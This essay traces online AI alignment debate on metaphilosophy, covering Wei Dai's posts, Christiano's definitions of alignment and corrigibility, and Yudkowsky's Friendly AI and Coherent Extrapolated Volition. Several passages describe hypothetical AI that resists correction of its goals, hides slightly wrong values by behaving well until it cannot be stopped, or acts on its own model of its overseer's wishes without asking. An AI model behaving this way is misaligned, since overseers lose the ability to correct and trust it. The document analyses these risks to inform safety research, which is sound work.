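# How online AI alignment discussion came to worry about AI's competence at philosophy

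## What metaphilosophy means and why it entered talk about AI

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress, and how to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad. It is a small academic subject with its own journal, *Metaphilosophy*, which Terry Bynum and Richard Reese founded in 1970. Under the working definition in the first issue, a central aim of the field is to explain why philosophy has no uncontested claims or arguments.

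Since about 2010, the word "metaphilosophy" has also appeared on internet forums about the future of AI. A few writers there, above all Wei Dai, argue that a good future with powerful AI depends on hard philosophical questions, and that nobody understands how philosophy is done well enough to build it into a machine.

Dai is a computer engineer, known mainly for early work on cryptography and digital money. In 1995 he released Crypto++, a free library of encryption code, and in 1998 he proposed b-money, an electronic cash scheme that the Bitcoin white paper later cited. In the 1990s he belonged to the Cypherpunks and Extropians mailing lists, where people argued about privacy technology and the far future. In Dai (2023), *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he says his interests moved from probability theory to decision theory and then to metaphilosophy. He guards his privacy, and when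 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviewed him for its podcast, it released an AI narration of an edited transcript.

Most of the debate took place on three connected websites. LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a community blog about reasoning and, increasingly, AI, where readers vote on posts and argue in the comments. The AI Alignment Forum is a narrower site for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. It shares many posts with LessWrong, including Dai (2019), *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Unlike academic journals, all three publish posts without peer review, and some of the best arguments are in comment threads. LessWrong files posts on this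 subject under the tag *Meta-Philosophy*. In February 2025 the tag had just under forty posts. Dai had written nine of them, including the oldest, from July 2010.

### A theorem and an insect

Suppose a government has an AI adviser, and a minister brings it two jobs. The railway wants a proof that its new signalling rules can never let two trains onto the same stretch of track at once. The agriculture department, which is about to license farms that raise billions of insects for animal feed, wants to know whether harm to an insect matters morally in itself.

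The railway proof is the easy one to handle, even if it was very hard to find. A mathematician can go through it line by line, or a proof-checking program can. Nobody has to trust the adviser or know how it came up with the argument, because a mistake will show up as a step that does not follow from the steps before it. (Whether the mathematical model matches the real railway is a further question, but engineers have ways to test that too.)

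The adviser can gather facts about insects, such as which species have nerve cells that respond to damage and whether an injured insect behaves as if it is in pain. These facts are very important and may settle part of the question, but they leave open what sort of inner life gives a creature a moral claim, how much evidence of it is enough, and whether a billion weak claims add up to more than one strong one. The adviser might write twenty clear pages concluding that insects don't matter, while a rival system writes twenty equally clear pages concluding that they do. The minister could check both for factual errors and contradictions, find none, and still not know which is right.

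The same thing happens with questions that look like mathematics. The minister could ask whether to choose a programme that will certainly save 500 lives or one with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion. Multiplying the chance by the number of lives gives the second programme an average of 1,000 lives saved, so a rule of maximising the average picks it. The rule would still pick it if the chance were a million times smaller and the prize a million times larger, and at some point most people balk. But rounding small chances down to zero also goes wrong. A person who accepts a one-in-a-million risk of death a million times, treating it as nothing each time, has about a 63% chance of dying. The adviser can do all of this arithmetic correctly, but arithmetic can't settle the philosophical question of whether to go by the average.

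*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) describes philosophy as what people do when they try to answer confusing questions for which they have no other established method. Dai's examples include insects and programs that learn from reward. He connects philosophy to a known weakness of machine learning, that a system trained on one kind of case often extrapolates more or less at random when it meets another kind. People sometimes do better, he argues, because they notice that a case is strange, feel confused, and stop to reason about it. An adviser that had no equivalent of this confusion, and answered the insect question as briskly as a question about train timetables, would be more dangerous.

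Dai also contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end a debate, perhaps after another round or two of finding and repairing flaws. He likens this to the class of problems that computer scientists call NP, whose solutions a computer can check quickly even when they are hard to find. In philosophy, he suggests, there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument and counterargument that would settle every question.

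Another of his comparisons is to the General Turing Machine, a theoretical computer that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described. The machine can change what it has already written, and it counts as having solved a problem if, after a finite number of changes, it reaches the right answer and never alters it again. Someone watching it knows that a solvable problem will come out right eventually, but can never tell whether the current answer is final. People who argue about insects are in that position at best, since nobody has shown that the argument converges at all.

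The contrast should not be overstated, because a claim that cannot be checked may still be known. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, grants that philosophical answers are "generally unverifiable" but denies that this puts them out of reach. He points out that people know many things no test could confirm, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago complete with false memories and old-looking rocks. He thinks philosophers have learned some hard things in the same way, for instance that logical positivism is false. The insect question may well have an answer that careful reasoning can find, but the minister has no way to tell from outside whether this particular piece of reasoning has found it.

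### Competence, alignment and corrigibility

The forum writers use "philosophical competence" to mean the ability to reach well-founded answers to philosophical questions, which an adviser would need for its view on insects to be worth having. Dai applies the term to AI systems and also to future civilisation as a whole. A civilisation has more of this competence if it would eventually notice that its view on insects was wrong. Metaphilosophy is relevant because it is hard to give a machine an ability that nobody can describe. Dai uses "solving" metaphilosophy to mean understanding philosophical reasoning as well as people now understand mathematical reasoning, at which point one could presumably program it.

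Intent alignment is a different property, though the two are easily confused. The debate relies on a definition from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who wrote in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) that an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He gave much the same definition on the podcast AXRP (2021), where his example of a misaligned system was one that works at cross purposes to humanity because it wants a future full of paperclips when people want to flourish.

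The key word in Christiano's definition is "trying". He compares the AI to a human assistant who tries their best and still makes mistakes. An assistant who buys apples because they believe their boss likes them, when the boss prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. Christiano explicitly says that an aligned AI can make moral errors, and that fixing them is mostly outside alignment as he defines it.

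In the farm example, the minister sincerely wants to avoid cruelty, and the adviser wants only to help her do so. After honest effort, the adviser concludes that nobody can be cruel to a beetle. If that conclusion is false, the adviser is intent-aligned but still supports cruelty on an enormous scale. A system could also be competent but misaligned, if it understood that insects matter and talked her out of believing it. Christiano deliberately kept his definition narrow because he wanted one term for the problem he thought most urgent and other terms for problems such as "solving philosophy".

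Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and to keep people informed and in charge. In the narrow sense, it means little more than letting someone use the off-switch. Christiano's post *Corrigibility* uses the term in the broadest possible sense. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and fix it if he did not, spare him unpleasant surprises, help him clarify his own preferences, and leave him in effective control of his resources. Researchers still study the idea. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), a machine-learning paper, defines corrigible goals as ones that allow changes requested through designated channels. It is motivated by the problem that a partly trained system often has an incentive to resist further changes to its goals.

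A corrigible adviser would lay out the case on both sides of the insect question, say what it was unsure of, and let the minister overrule it or have it retrained. That is much safer than an adviser that acts on its own conclusion. But someone has to recognise a mistake before it can be corrected. An engineer who finds a bad step in the railway proof can send it back. It is much less clear who would catch a bad step in the insect essay, particularly if the adviser reasons better than its readers. Adelstein's appearance on the Forethought podcast touched on whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to judge work above one's own level.

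### The concern, and the usual reply

With these terms in place the concern is short enough to set out as a chain of premises.

1. Some choices that nobody can undo turn on the answers to philosophical questions.
2. People do not have those answers.
3. Nobody can specify a method for finding them, so nobody can write such a method into a machine.
4. AI may speed up technology, and bring the irreversible choices closer, before people have either the answers or the method.

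If all four hold, people may soon make permanent choices, or let machines make them, based on answers that no one has good reason to trust. This could happen even if the AI advisers meant well, so writers who hold this view treat it as an addition to the more familiar worry that AI systems will turn against their makers.

Much of the worry depends on mistakes being irreversible. A later government that changes its mind about beetles can revoke a farm licence, although it can do nothing for the beetles already dead. The writers are concerned with larger choices that would be harder to undo. A civilisation might settle other star systems on a plan that gives insects no moral weight and includes insect farming, or it might hand its institutions to AI systems whose values no later generation can change. People on the forums call this lock-in. Dai expects that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical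 ideas would waste value on an astronomical scale or beyond, losing most of the good that the universe's resources could have supported.

People might need to get few philosophical questions right for their descendants to live happy lives, but nearly all of them right to reach the best possible future. A LessWrong user, William_S, made this distinction in a comment on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Dai conceded a significant chance that people get lucky and a fairly good future turns out not to require much philosophy, but he did not think it wise to rely on that. The argument is therefore a claim about risk and where effort should go, and does not prove that things will end badly.

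The least contested step in the argument is that people lack the answers. Philosophers disagree about nearly all of these questions, and humanity has worked on some of them for thousands of years. Metaphilosophy comes in because people also lack a well-understood method for finding the answers. Dai thinks people have a way of making progress, perhaps a fully general one, but that it is painfully slow and nobody can say explicitly what it consists of. In the same discussion he guessed that settling the important questions would probably take at least a hundred years.

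One reason to expect AI to improve faster at technical work than at philosophy is that a system is easier to train when someone can mark its answers right or wrong. People can check proofs, chip designs and chess moves this way, but ethics has no answer key. Dai adds that companies will probably pay far more for technical ability than for philosophical ability, and so may build systems with a worse balance between the two than people have now. A reader could accept the rest of the argument and still doubt this forecast, for instance because general intelligence might improve an AI's ethics about as fast as its engineering.

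The standard reply is deferral, a plan that Christiano did much to develop. People would build AI that is intent aligned and corrigible, and settle the hard philosophical questions later with its help. Under this plan, the adviser never needs to be right about insects by itself, as long as it keeps people safe, informed and in charge until they have worked out an answer.

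## 2001 to 2010: from giving an AI good values to giving it the ability to do philosophy

In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky did not think an AI's designers could count on staying in charge of it, which they would need to do for it to keep deferring to them. He expected the AI to improve itself far past the human level, possibly very fast, and thought it prudent to assume that nobody could then restrain it by force. The AI would have to keep learning what was good without much help.

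### Goals the programmers have not finished writing

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a design for "Friendly AI", his name for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He wrote the document for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The simplest way to build a friendly AI would be to define its goal as a written description of friendly behaviour, such as fulfilling requests and respecting people's wishes. Yudkowsky thought this unsafe. If the programmers later found a mistake in the description and tried to fix it, the AI would resist, because a corrected AI would no longer pursue its current goal. He wanted the goal to be something outside the AI, called Friendliness, which the AI knows only imperfectly. The AI would treat the written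 description as its best guess about Friendliness, and whatever the programmers say as evidence. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. The action then has an 81% chance of being truly Friendly, so the AI has a reason to keep in touch with people who can help it become more certain.

The AI would give heavy but limited weight to what its programmers said. In one of Yudkowsky's calculations, the AI starts out 90% sure that an action is Friendly. If the programmers approve, it becomes 99.86% sure. If they say nothing, it still becomes about 95% sure, because people are more likely to speak up about something bad. But an AI that read about human nature on the internet might conclude that there was a 0.2% chance that the programmers were badly deluded about their own reliability. After that, nothing they told it could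 make it more than 99.8% sure.

Yudkowsky also expected the AI to generalize from individual instructions. He imagined programmers telling a traffic controller, one vehicle at a time, that several thousand vehicles should travel at 40 miles per hour. Almost any intelligent system would form an expectation about the speed of vehicle 4,145 before being told. He wanted the AI to do the same with ethics, by looking for the reasons behind its programmers' moral judgements and using those reasons to correct the judgements. Ideally, it would act well even if every programmer was wrong about what acting well meant, and people would have more reason to trust its philosophy than the programmers'.

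He saw that this could go badly. He used the term "philosophical crisis" for when an AI discovers something that undermines nearly everything its programmers taught it. It might catch them in a deliberate lie about its goals, or run into a moral question unlike any they had thought about. He hoped an AI could get through a crisis partly through greater intelligence and partly by examining where its own goals came from and picking out the faulty influences. He also suggested "wisdom tournaments", exercises in which the AI asks how a cruder version of itself would have coped with a problem its design did not allow for.

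These are reasonable hopes, but they leave open how the AI would tell a good revision of its philosophy from a bad one. Yudkowsky's test was that an ideally reasonable person who checked the AI's reasoning would find no errors, which assumes that someone already knows what errors in philosophy look like. The design also takes for granted two philosophical positions that come from the designers. The AI revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability given new evidence, and it ranks actions by multiplying how good an outcome would be by how likely it is.

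### Asking what humanity would want

By 2004 Yudkowsky had an answer to what the goal should be. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he does not know that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would obey his request but not help him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

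Fred can also make deeper mistakes. Suppose he has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, when in fact it is because he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Extrapolating someone's volition means predicting what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky would also have the AI consider how people would influence one another as they matured.

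Yudkowsky proposed that the first powerful AI should do this for everybody and act where the results agree. A strong and clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to be more careful about making things happen than about preventing them. An 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the world's supply. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut down.

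What mattered most for the later debate was that the programmers' first version did not have to be the final one. Its main job was to find out what people, on reflection, would want to replace it with. On SL4, a mailing list for discussing advanced AI, Yudkowsky explained that the extrapolated wishes of humankind might lead to a different way of extrapolating them, or to a program that was not a Friendly AI. Writers later called this approach indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of a list of values. Tarleton (2010) restates the plan in a report with the same main title, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, and says its attraction is that it avoids the philosophical and ethical trouble of programming in any particular moral theory.

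This plan gets its philosophical competence from people. Yudkowsky doubted that there was one grand moral theory to discover, but he thought that if some argument were good enough that anyone with an open mind had to accept it, the extrapolated people would accept it too. He wanted the AI to predict how people would gradually work through moral questions. If it could predict people doing philosophy, nobody would need to describe how philosophy works.

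The designers still had to make some choices themselves, as Yudkowsky acknowledged: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." They had to decide whose wishes counted at the start, and he chose everyone alive at the time. They also had to decide whether to combine everyone's wishes or give each person a separate AI-run world. He argued for combining them, because a collective system could later choose to split up, but separate ones could never vote to change the rules that governed them all. He added that an infant's own extrapolated wishes might not include growing up into a human adult. He wondered whether to appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, but worried that this would let the past veto the future. An American from 1800, for example, would have found much of the year 2000 horrifying.

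The extrapolated people could in principle overrule any of these choices, including how the AI reasons. But to predict what they would say, the first version already needs a prior, the probabilities a reasoner starts with before it has any evidence. It also needs a decision theory, a rule for choosing what to do given its beliefs and goals. If either is wrong, the prediction that is supposed to expose the mistake may be wrong too.

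Yudkowsky presented the plan as unfinished. He thought of a revision two days after writing the essay. He also warned readers that arguing about what a Friendly AI should want was easy and fun, but distracted from the harder problem of building an AI that reliably wanted whatever its designers chose.

### How Dai came to metaphilosophy

Wei Dai reached the same problem through priors and decision theories. He writes in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that he was interested in science at about ten and by about fifteen had discovered the philosophy of science, which asks why the scientific method works. At about twenty he came to think that Bayesian probability, combined with the universal prior, answered that question elegantly.

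The universal prior treats everything an agent will observe as a string of ones and zeros that some computer program might have produced. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program that is one bit longer counts half as much. The probability of a string is the sum of the weights of all the programs whose output begins with it. This gives exact meaning to the old advice to prefer simple theories, because a simple theory is one with a short program.

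Dai then got stuck on puzzles in which people are unsure who or where they are. In one, someone tosses a fair coin while you sleep and makes a perfect copy of you only if it lands tails. When you wake up, the probability of heads might seem to be one half, because the coin is fair. But if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of all awakenings would follow heads. Dai says he and others made some progress on puzzles about copying and forgetting, but that a full solution seemed really hard.

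At about twenty-five he moved on to decision theory, partly because he had read that probability comes from it and partly because it might matter for AI. Decision theory also turned out to be hard. At about thirty-five he asked where it comes from and concluded that it comes from philosophers doing philosophy. He then wanted to know what doing philosophy involves and whether an AI could do it.

### The dilemma of 2010

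Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, posted on LessWrong on 27 July 2010, begins with a dilemma. To create Friendly AI, people seem to need either to solve most of the outstanding problems in philosophy or to solve metaphilosophy well enough to program an AI to do philosophy, and they have only decades to do it. Dai wasn't optimistic about either, but thought metaphilosophy might be slightly easier, or at least that fewer people had tried it. The post does not discuss whether Yudkowsky's 2004 plan, in which the AI predicts people doing philosophy, might avoid the dilemma. Dai returned to that kind of design in 2013, when he compared three ways of getting philosophy into an AI.

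He thought a good first step was to ask why humans can do philosophy at all. As evidence that they can, he cited the history of probability. People once had no concept of it. They then studied gambling and averages, came to treat probability as a degree of belief, developed the universal prior, and most recently realised that even this was probably wrong or incomplete. It is surprising that evolved creatures could do any of this, because natural selection does not plan ahead, and it is hard to see how such an ability would have helped foragers or farmers.

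Dai offered three possible explanations, and said that he did not know how to tell which was right.

1. Almost any mind can do philosophy, and the minds that can't are unusual.
2. Evolution produced the ability by accident while selecting for something else.
3. The ability is rare, evolution was unlikely to produce it, and human beings were lucky.

The answer affects whether an AI would be able to do philosophy, although Dai did not spell this out in the post. An AI will probably pick up the ability without special effort if nearly every mind has it, but a very intelligent AI could easily lack it if people have it by luck.

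Several commenters favoured the explanation that the ability to do philosophy was an accident. One parodied the post by replacing "philosophy" with "astronomy" and asking how creatures that never needed to study galaxies had come to understand them. The implication was that good eyes are useful for other reasons, and general reasoning may be too. Another commenter thought that people had evolved to tell stories and win political arguments, and that this would be enough to let them do philosophy, though not very well. About eight years later someone suggested as a compromise that the skill of looking for simple general principles is nearly universal, but the principles a creature finds depend on what it is like. If that is right, an alien or an AI might be excellent at philosophy and still reach conclusions that no human would accept.

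Dai was also puzzled by a difference between decision theory and ethics. If Bayesian reasoning with the universal prior is mistaken, the mistake seems to be objective and independent of how human brains work, and a mind that can't see it seems defective. In ethics, objective truths either do not exist or are much harder to find, and Yudkowsky thought that what people mean by morality is a large and complicated computation particular to human minds. Dai asked why the two subjects should differ when both are about what one ought to do, and whether the intuition about the defective mind was right. In the comments he said he sometimes suspected that morality was objective and that people were too philosophically incompetent to have noticed.

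One commenter challenged the idea of a defective mind, arguing that a mind that loses money on bets might not have making money as its goal. Another replied that this argument works for goals but not for beliefs, because a mind that loses money by expecting the wrong outcome has made a mistake whatever it wants.

### An intelligent mind that cannot change its prior

Dai's example of a mind that is intelligent but can't do philosophy was an agent that always maximises its expected score, reasons by Bayes' rule, and starts with the universal prior. It could predict and plan extremely well, but it could never realise that its prior was wrong.

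The difficulty comes from a limit on computers. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A device that could do this is called a halting oracle. Nobody has evidence that such devices exist, but most people would not call them strictly impossible. Suppose you find a black box that seems to be one, and you ask it questions whose answers you already know.

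Someone might think there is one chance in a billion that the box is a real oracle, and otherwise assume that it guesses at random. Each correct answer is twice as likely from an oracle as from a guesser, so it doubles the odds in favour of the oracle. After thirty correct answers in a row the two explanations are about equally likely, and after sixty the oracle is about a billion times more likely.

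Now take an agent whose prior covers only worlds that a program could produce. A world with a halting oracle in it is not one of these, so the agent gives it a probability of exactly zero. Bayes' rule says that the new probability of a hypothesis is

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

If P(hypothesis) is zero, the top line is zero whatever the other numbers are, so the probability stays at zero after sixty correct answers or any larger number.

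A broader prior does not obviously solve the problem. Dai had argued in an earlier post that the same thing happens with a prior that covers every world a given formal language can describe. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no such language can define truth for its own sentences, so the prior would again give probability zero to a device that always correctly identified the true ones. A person would think such a device very unlikely but not impossible. A critic replied that every system of description has this gap, so it can't be a reason to prefer one system over another, and that one has to stop at some point.

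The agent is less handicapped than the example suggests, however. Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments that its prior includes every computable way of predicting the world, presumably including the one a human brain uses. If a person predicted the box well, the program that imitates that person would gain weight, and the agent would soon predict the box just as well. A commenter who had been defending Dai thought about this for two days and then apologised for having been wrong. He had pictured the prior as a list of possible universes, but it is a list of programs that produce observations. For any finite string of answers, even one that came from an oracle, some program prints it, so the agent never gives zero probability to anything it could actually see. It could learn to trust the box, perhaps by supposing that the box is an ordinary computer searching through an enormous number of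 proofs.

Dai still argued that a person can make a prediction in symbols without being able to calculate it. His example used the Busy Beaver function, BB(n), which is the largest number of marks that a simple computer with n internal states can write before it stops. It grows faster than anything a program can calculate. If a long string of ones has a zero at positions BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, someone who has spotted the pattern can describe where the next zero will be in a few symbols. The agent needs a program that reaches the number, and each such program is so much longer than the last that the agent gives it almost no weight and does not bet on the next zero. Dai claimed that a person could do infinitely better than the agent in a betting game of this kind. Yudkowsky thought that an agent that reasoned in symbols might make better decisions in such a world, but did not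 accept that it would better predict what it would observe. Dai admitted that explaining how anyone could come to suspect a Busy Beaver pattern without a hint was a deep problem.

So the zero prior does not make the agent a bad forecaster. The agent's narrower limitation is that it can only move weight among the programs it started with, whereas a person who learns about the gap in the universal prior can decide that the prior was a poor choice and look for a better one. Whether the person is right to do so is open to dispute. One commenter asked Dai what reason he had, besides intuition, to think that human intuition was right about the oracle and the universal prior wrong.

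Dai thought the agent would also be unable to see that Bayesian updating is sometimes the wrong thing to do. Commenters used the example of counterfactual mugging, in which a perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicted that you would pay on tails. Someone planning before the toss should choose to pay on tails, since that plan is worth $4,950 on average. But an agent that updates on seeing tails knows that the $10,000 is gone, and keeps its $100. Under Dai's own proposal, updateless decision theory, the agent follows the plan that looked best at the start. He first thought of it while working on the puzzles about copies. Some commenters were not persuaded, and one insisted that Bayesian updating is always right and that the only problem is how to do it efficiently.

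### What counts as philosophy

The post drew 266 comments, and a common complaint was that Dai had never defined philosophy. One critic thought he had counted mathematics and economics as philosophy to show that philosophy succeeds, then contrasted philosophy with mathematics in the rest of the post. This is a serious objection to a plan for programming philosophy into a machine, because a programmer needs to know what the machine is supposed to do.

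Another commenter observed that people stop calling a question philosophical once it gets a definite answer. Physics used to be natural philosophy, and economics grew out of moral philosophy. The commenter concluded that philosophy is roughly the study of confusing questions, much as Dai would put it in 2019. Dai agreed, and thought this explained philosophy's reputation for making no progress, since people judge it by the questions that are still confusing. A sceptic then asked how many fields had split off from philosophy in the last 30, 100 or 150 years. Suggestions included psychology in the late nineteenth century and mathematical logic by about 1930, but one commenter who went through the history concluded that no new field had appeared in the last thirty years. Another pointed out that both sides could classify thinkers to suit their own case, because philosophers claim most successful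 thinkers as their own while sceptics assume that anyone who found something useful can't have been doing philosophy.

It was also unclear who should decide whether philosophy had made progress. Dai said that almost all philosophers accepted Bayesian updating and expected utility maximisation. One commenter guessed from conversations that 80% of professional philosophers weren't familiar with either. A philosophy graduate student was more favourable, reporting that few specialists in the theory of knowledge rejected degrees of belief, but that many doubted Bayesian methods would help with the questions they cared about. These claims aren't good evidence of what philosophers think, but they show that even Dai's own readers disputed his best example of philosophical progress.

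Another worry was that people, like the agent, can make mistakes they will never notice. Dai thought there was a reasonable chance that people have no permanent blind spots, because a single general ability to philosophise might eventually overcome them all. Someone replied that people might equally well avoid permanent blind spots by using so many unrelated rules of thumb that the rules never all fail in the same place. An engineer would much prefer Dai's explanation, since one ability is easier to understand and copy than many rules of thumb.

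One reader doubted that philosophers could find out which version is true just by thinking, and expected the answer to require a lot of neuroscience, psychology and linguistics. Dai replied that people might once have said the same about decision theory, before John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the theory of expected utility without any of those sciences. He agreed that trying several approaches at once would be sensible.

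## 2011 to 2014: three ways to get philosophy into an AI, and Bostrom's "philosophy with a deadline"

In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, Wei Dai (2013) turned his dilemma into a comparison of three designs. He asked how the builders of a Friendly AI could deal with philosophical questions that nobody has answered. He put "Friendliness" in quotation marks because he wanted an AI that would minimise "astronomical waste", not just one that avoids disasters. The term came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Dai used it broadly for all the value a civilisation loses by not making the best use of the universe's resources.

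Such an AI would need to know which arrangements of matter are valuable, which is a question of moral philosophy. Dai thought moral philosophy depended on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics, among other subjects. The AI would also need the right decision theory and theory of knowledge, or it might keep making bad decisions forever.

### Dai's three designs

In Normative AI, the most direct design, the builders answer every philosophical question in advance and write the answers into the program. They would have to make up for philosophers' slow progress and also anticipate every question the AI might meet until the end of the universe. Dai gave examples, such as what to do about agents that can be copied, or about an AI whose picture of what the world is made of changes completely, but he worried about the questions nobody has thought of. A mistake would also be hard to catch,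 because an AI with slightly wrong values may have reason to behave well until nobody can stop it. Partly for this reason, a critic who disagreed with Dai about much else called Normative AI by far the worst design.

Black-Box Metaphilosophical AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers to answer philosophical questions, without the builders understanding what those philosophers do. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition is close to this, and Dai gave a proposal by Paul Christiano as an example. The builders must still find a way to define what the philosophers would conclude and make the AI care about it. Dai objected that the AI would need superhuman abilities to work this out, so it would be very powerful before it had any answers, and it was unclear to him what would prevent a disaster in the meantime. He added in the comments that tests would not help much, because a weak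 version might give answers too poor to show whether a strong one would be safe, and a strong version with a bug might get out of control.

In White-Box Metaphilosophical AI, the approach his 2010 post had pointed towards, the builders would first solve metaphilosophy and then write the solution as an algorithm. If they got it wrong, the AI might reason badly about everything, but Dai thought they would have a better chance of noticing. They could run the program with little computing power, read the philosophy it produced, fix the bugs and slowly scale it up, long before it could outwit them. This advantage depends on people being able to recognise good philosophy, which the minister with two essays about insects could not do. Someone who understood philosophy well enough to program it presumably could, but any mistake in their theory could also affect how they judged the program's output.

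Dai still thought, as he had in 2010, that metaphilosophy might be the most promising route, although he saw no clear hints about how to proceed. He concluded that people probably could not solve these problems with high confidence until they became much smarter, and he wanted them to raise human intelligence before building a Friendly AI. One argument for this order, made in a comment, was that embryo selection is ordinary science and engineering, which people are generally good at, and that a failed first attempt would not end the world.

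### What the replies disputed

Some readers rejected the goal. A user called cousin_it would have been happy with an AI that made people on Earth better off and left them the option of settling the universe later. Another user leaned towards negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most, and did not think people really wanted to avoid astronomical waste. Dai answered that an AI meant to prevent astronomical suffering would face the same philosophical problems. cousin_it's more modest AI is harder to dismiss, but when someone asked how it would stop people from simulating private hells, the reply was that it would need power over people, though not over the whole universe. An AI with that job would still face the philosophical problem of deciding what counts as a hell.

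One commenter thought the black-box design was less mysterious than Dai made it sound. The builders could write a program simulating a team of philosophers with plenty of time, and define the AI's goal as whatever the program eventually outputs. The AI would protect this definition even before it knew the answer, so the team could work in safety after the immediate dangers had passed. People could test brain simulation separately, and test the AI on simpler programs they already understood. Dai admitted that he had misread the proposal as one where the AI developed the simulations itself. He still thought it might come too late, because an AI loosely inspired by the brain, or a poor copy of a brain, would probably arrive before accurate simulations did.

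Another commenter doubted that the white-box design was possible, and used Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion as an example. Parfit found that some plausible principles about populations imply that a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of very happy people. Philosophers have looked for a way out ever since, and the commenter argued that they started looking because the conclusion conflicted with their values, not because it broke a rule of logic. An algorithm for philosophy would have to contain those values, so the white-box design would become a mixture of the other two.

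This objection is strong against an algorithm that contains no values, but weaker against one that starts from people's intuitions and has explicit rules for revising them. The builders of the second kind would need to understand how people weigh an intuition against an argument, but would not need to know in advance which intuitions survive. Nobody in the thread offered rules for revising intuitions.

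The longest exchange was with a commenter who had published black-box designs and denied that they needed superhuman ability. He asked Dai to imagine working for an alien with very different values, and argued that Dai could surely serve it well by gathering resources, keeping it safe and leaving it in control. Dai agreed, as long as he was no cleverer than the alien. But if the alien upgraded him, Dai said, he might come to believe that his model of its values was as good as the alien itself, act on the model without asking, and be disastrously wrong. The alien could have learned little about this risk from his good behaviour before the upgrade.

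The commenter replied that intelligence would grow in small steps. If agent Z could make a certain catastrophic mistake, agent Y, which is nearly as clever, could probably foresee it and warn the overseer, who would then prefer a cautious plan. Dai was sceptical of such theoretical arguments when the system has a lot of computing power, and would have avoided pressing the button except under the pressure of a race. The two were close on one point, since the commenter thought that with no time pressure, the safest course would be for people to think about philosophy and strategy without AI, perhaps for a very long time.

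They also disagreed about how much caution would slow a project down. The commenter guessed that a careful project would be about 1% less productive than a careless one. The objection was that an AI might have to explain each improvement to its overseer in terms a person can follow, which could easily take more work than inventing the improvement. The commenter answered that the overseer need not ask for an explanation every time. If an explanation takes a hundred times as much work as the project, and the overseer demands one in 10,000 cases, explanations still add an average of 1% to the work. But an AI that doesn't know when it will be asked may have to prepare to explain every time. They never settled how much of that preparation it could skip.

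### Who checks the designers

Each of these designs needs people who can judge when it is ready. Dai had raised this problem a year earlier in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012). Some people at the Singularity Institute accepted that the project might turn out to be too dangerous, but wanted to investigate properly before giving up. Dai thought that even the investigation was risky if the investigators were not fully rational. They might overrate their abilities, refuse to abandon years of work, or grow attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers. If the group decided to stop, a member who disagreed might leave and start a rival team with the dangerous knowledge.

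*Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), a plan for recruiting researchers to the institute, proposed choosing the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined candidates and trying them out for three months. A commenter objected that a highly rational person would be very uncertain about morality and might not come across as altruistic. So even the recruiters would need a view on how certain a rational person should be about ethics, which is a philosophical question.

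Others preferred to rely on institutional checks rather than on better people. One pointed to a NASA software team whose testers had a semi-antagonistic relationship with its programmers. Another suggested copying cryptography, where dozens of teams submit designs for a standard and attack one another's. Commenters also discussed a method publishers use, in which two proofreaders check the same book and the overlap between their lists shows roughly how many errors both missed. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15 and 12 are on both lists, the book probably has about 20 × 15 / 12 = 25 errors, and they have found 23 of them.

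The calculation assumes that the proofreaders miss things independently. A commenter quoted research showing that programmers on separate teams tend to make some of the same mistakes, though it still supported using several teams. Philosophers who have read the same books and share the same intuitions probably have even more mistakes in common, so two teams that agree that beetles don't matter may both be overlooking the same thing.

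Luke Muehlhauser, executive director of what was by then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to Dai around the beginning of September 2013. He wrote that he had no special insight into the problem but hoped it would become clearer with time, since MIRI was years away from recruiting a Friendly AI team. He was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should ever build such an AI itself. In the meantime he wanted to gather talented young people around concrete problems, partly because trying to solve them would reveal how hard they were. He also thought people do philosophy best from within a science.

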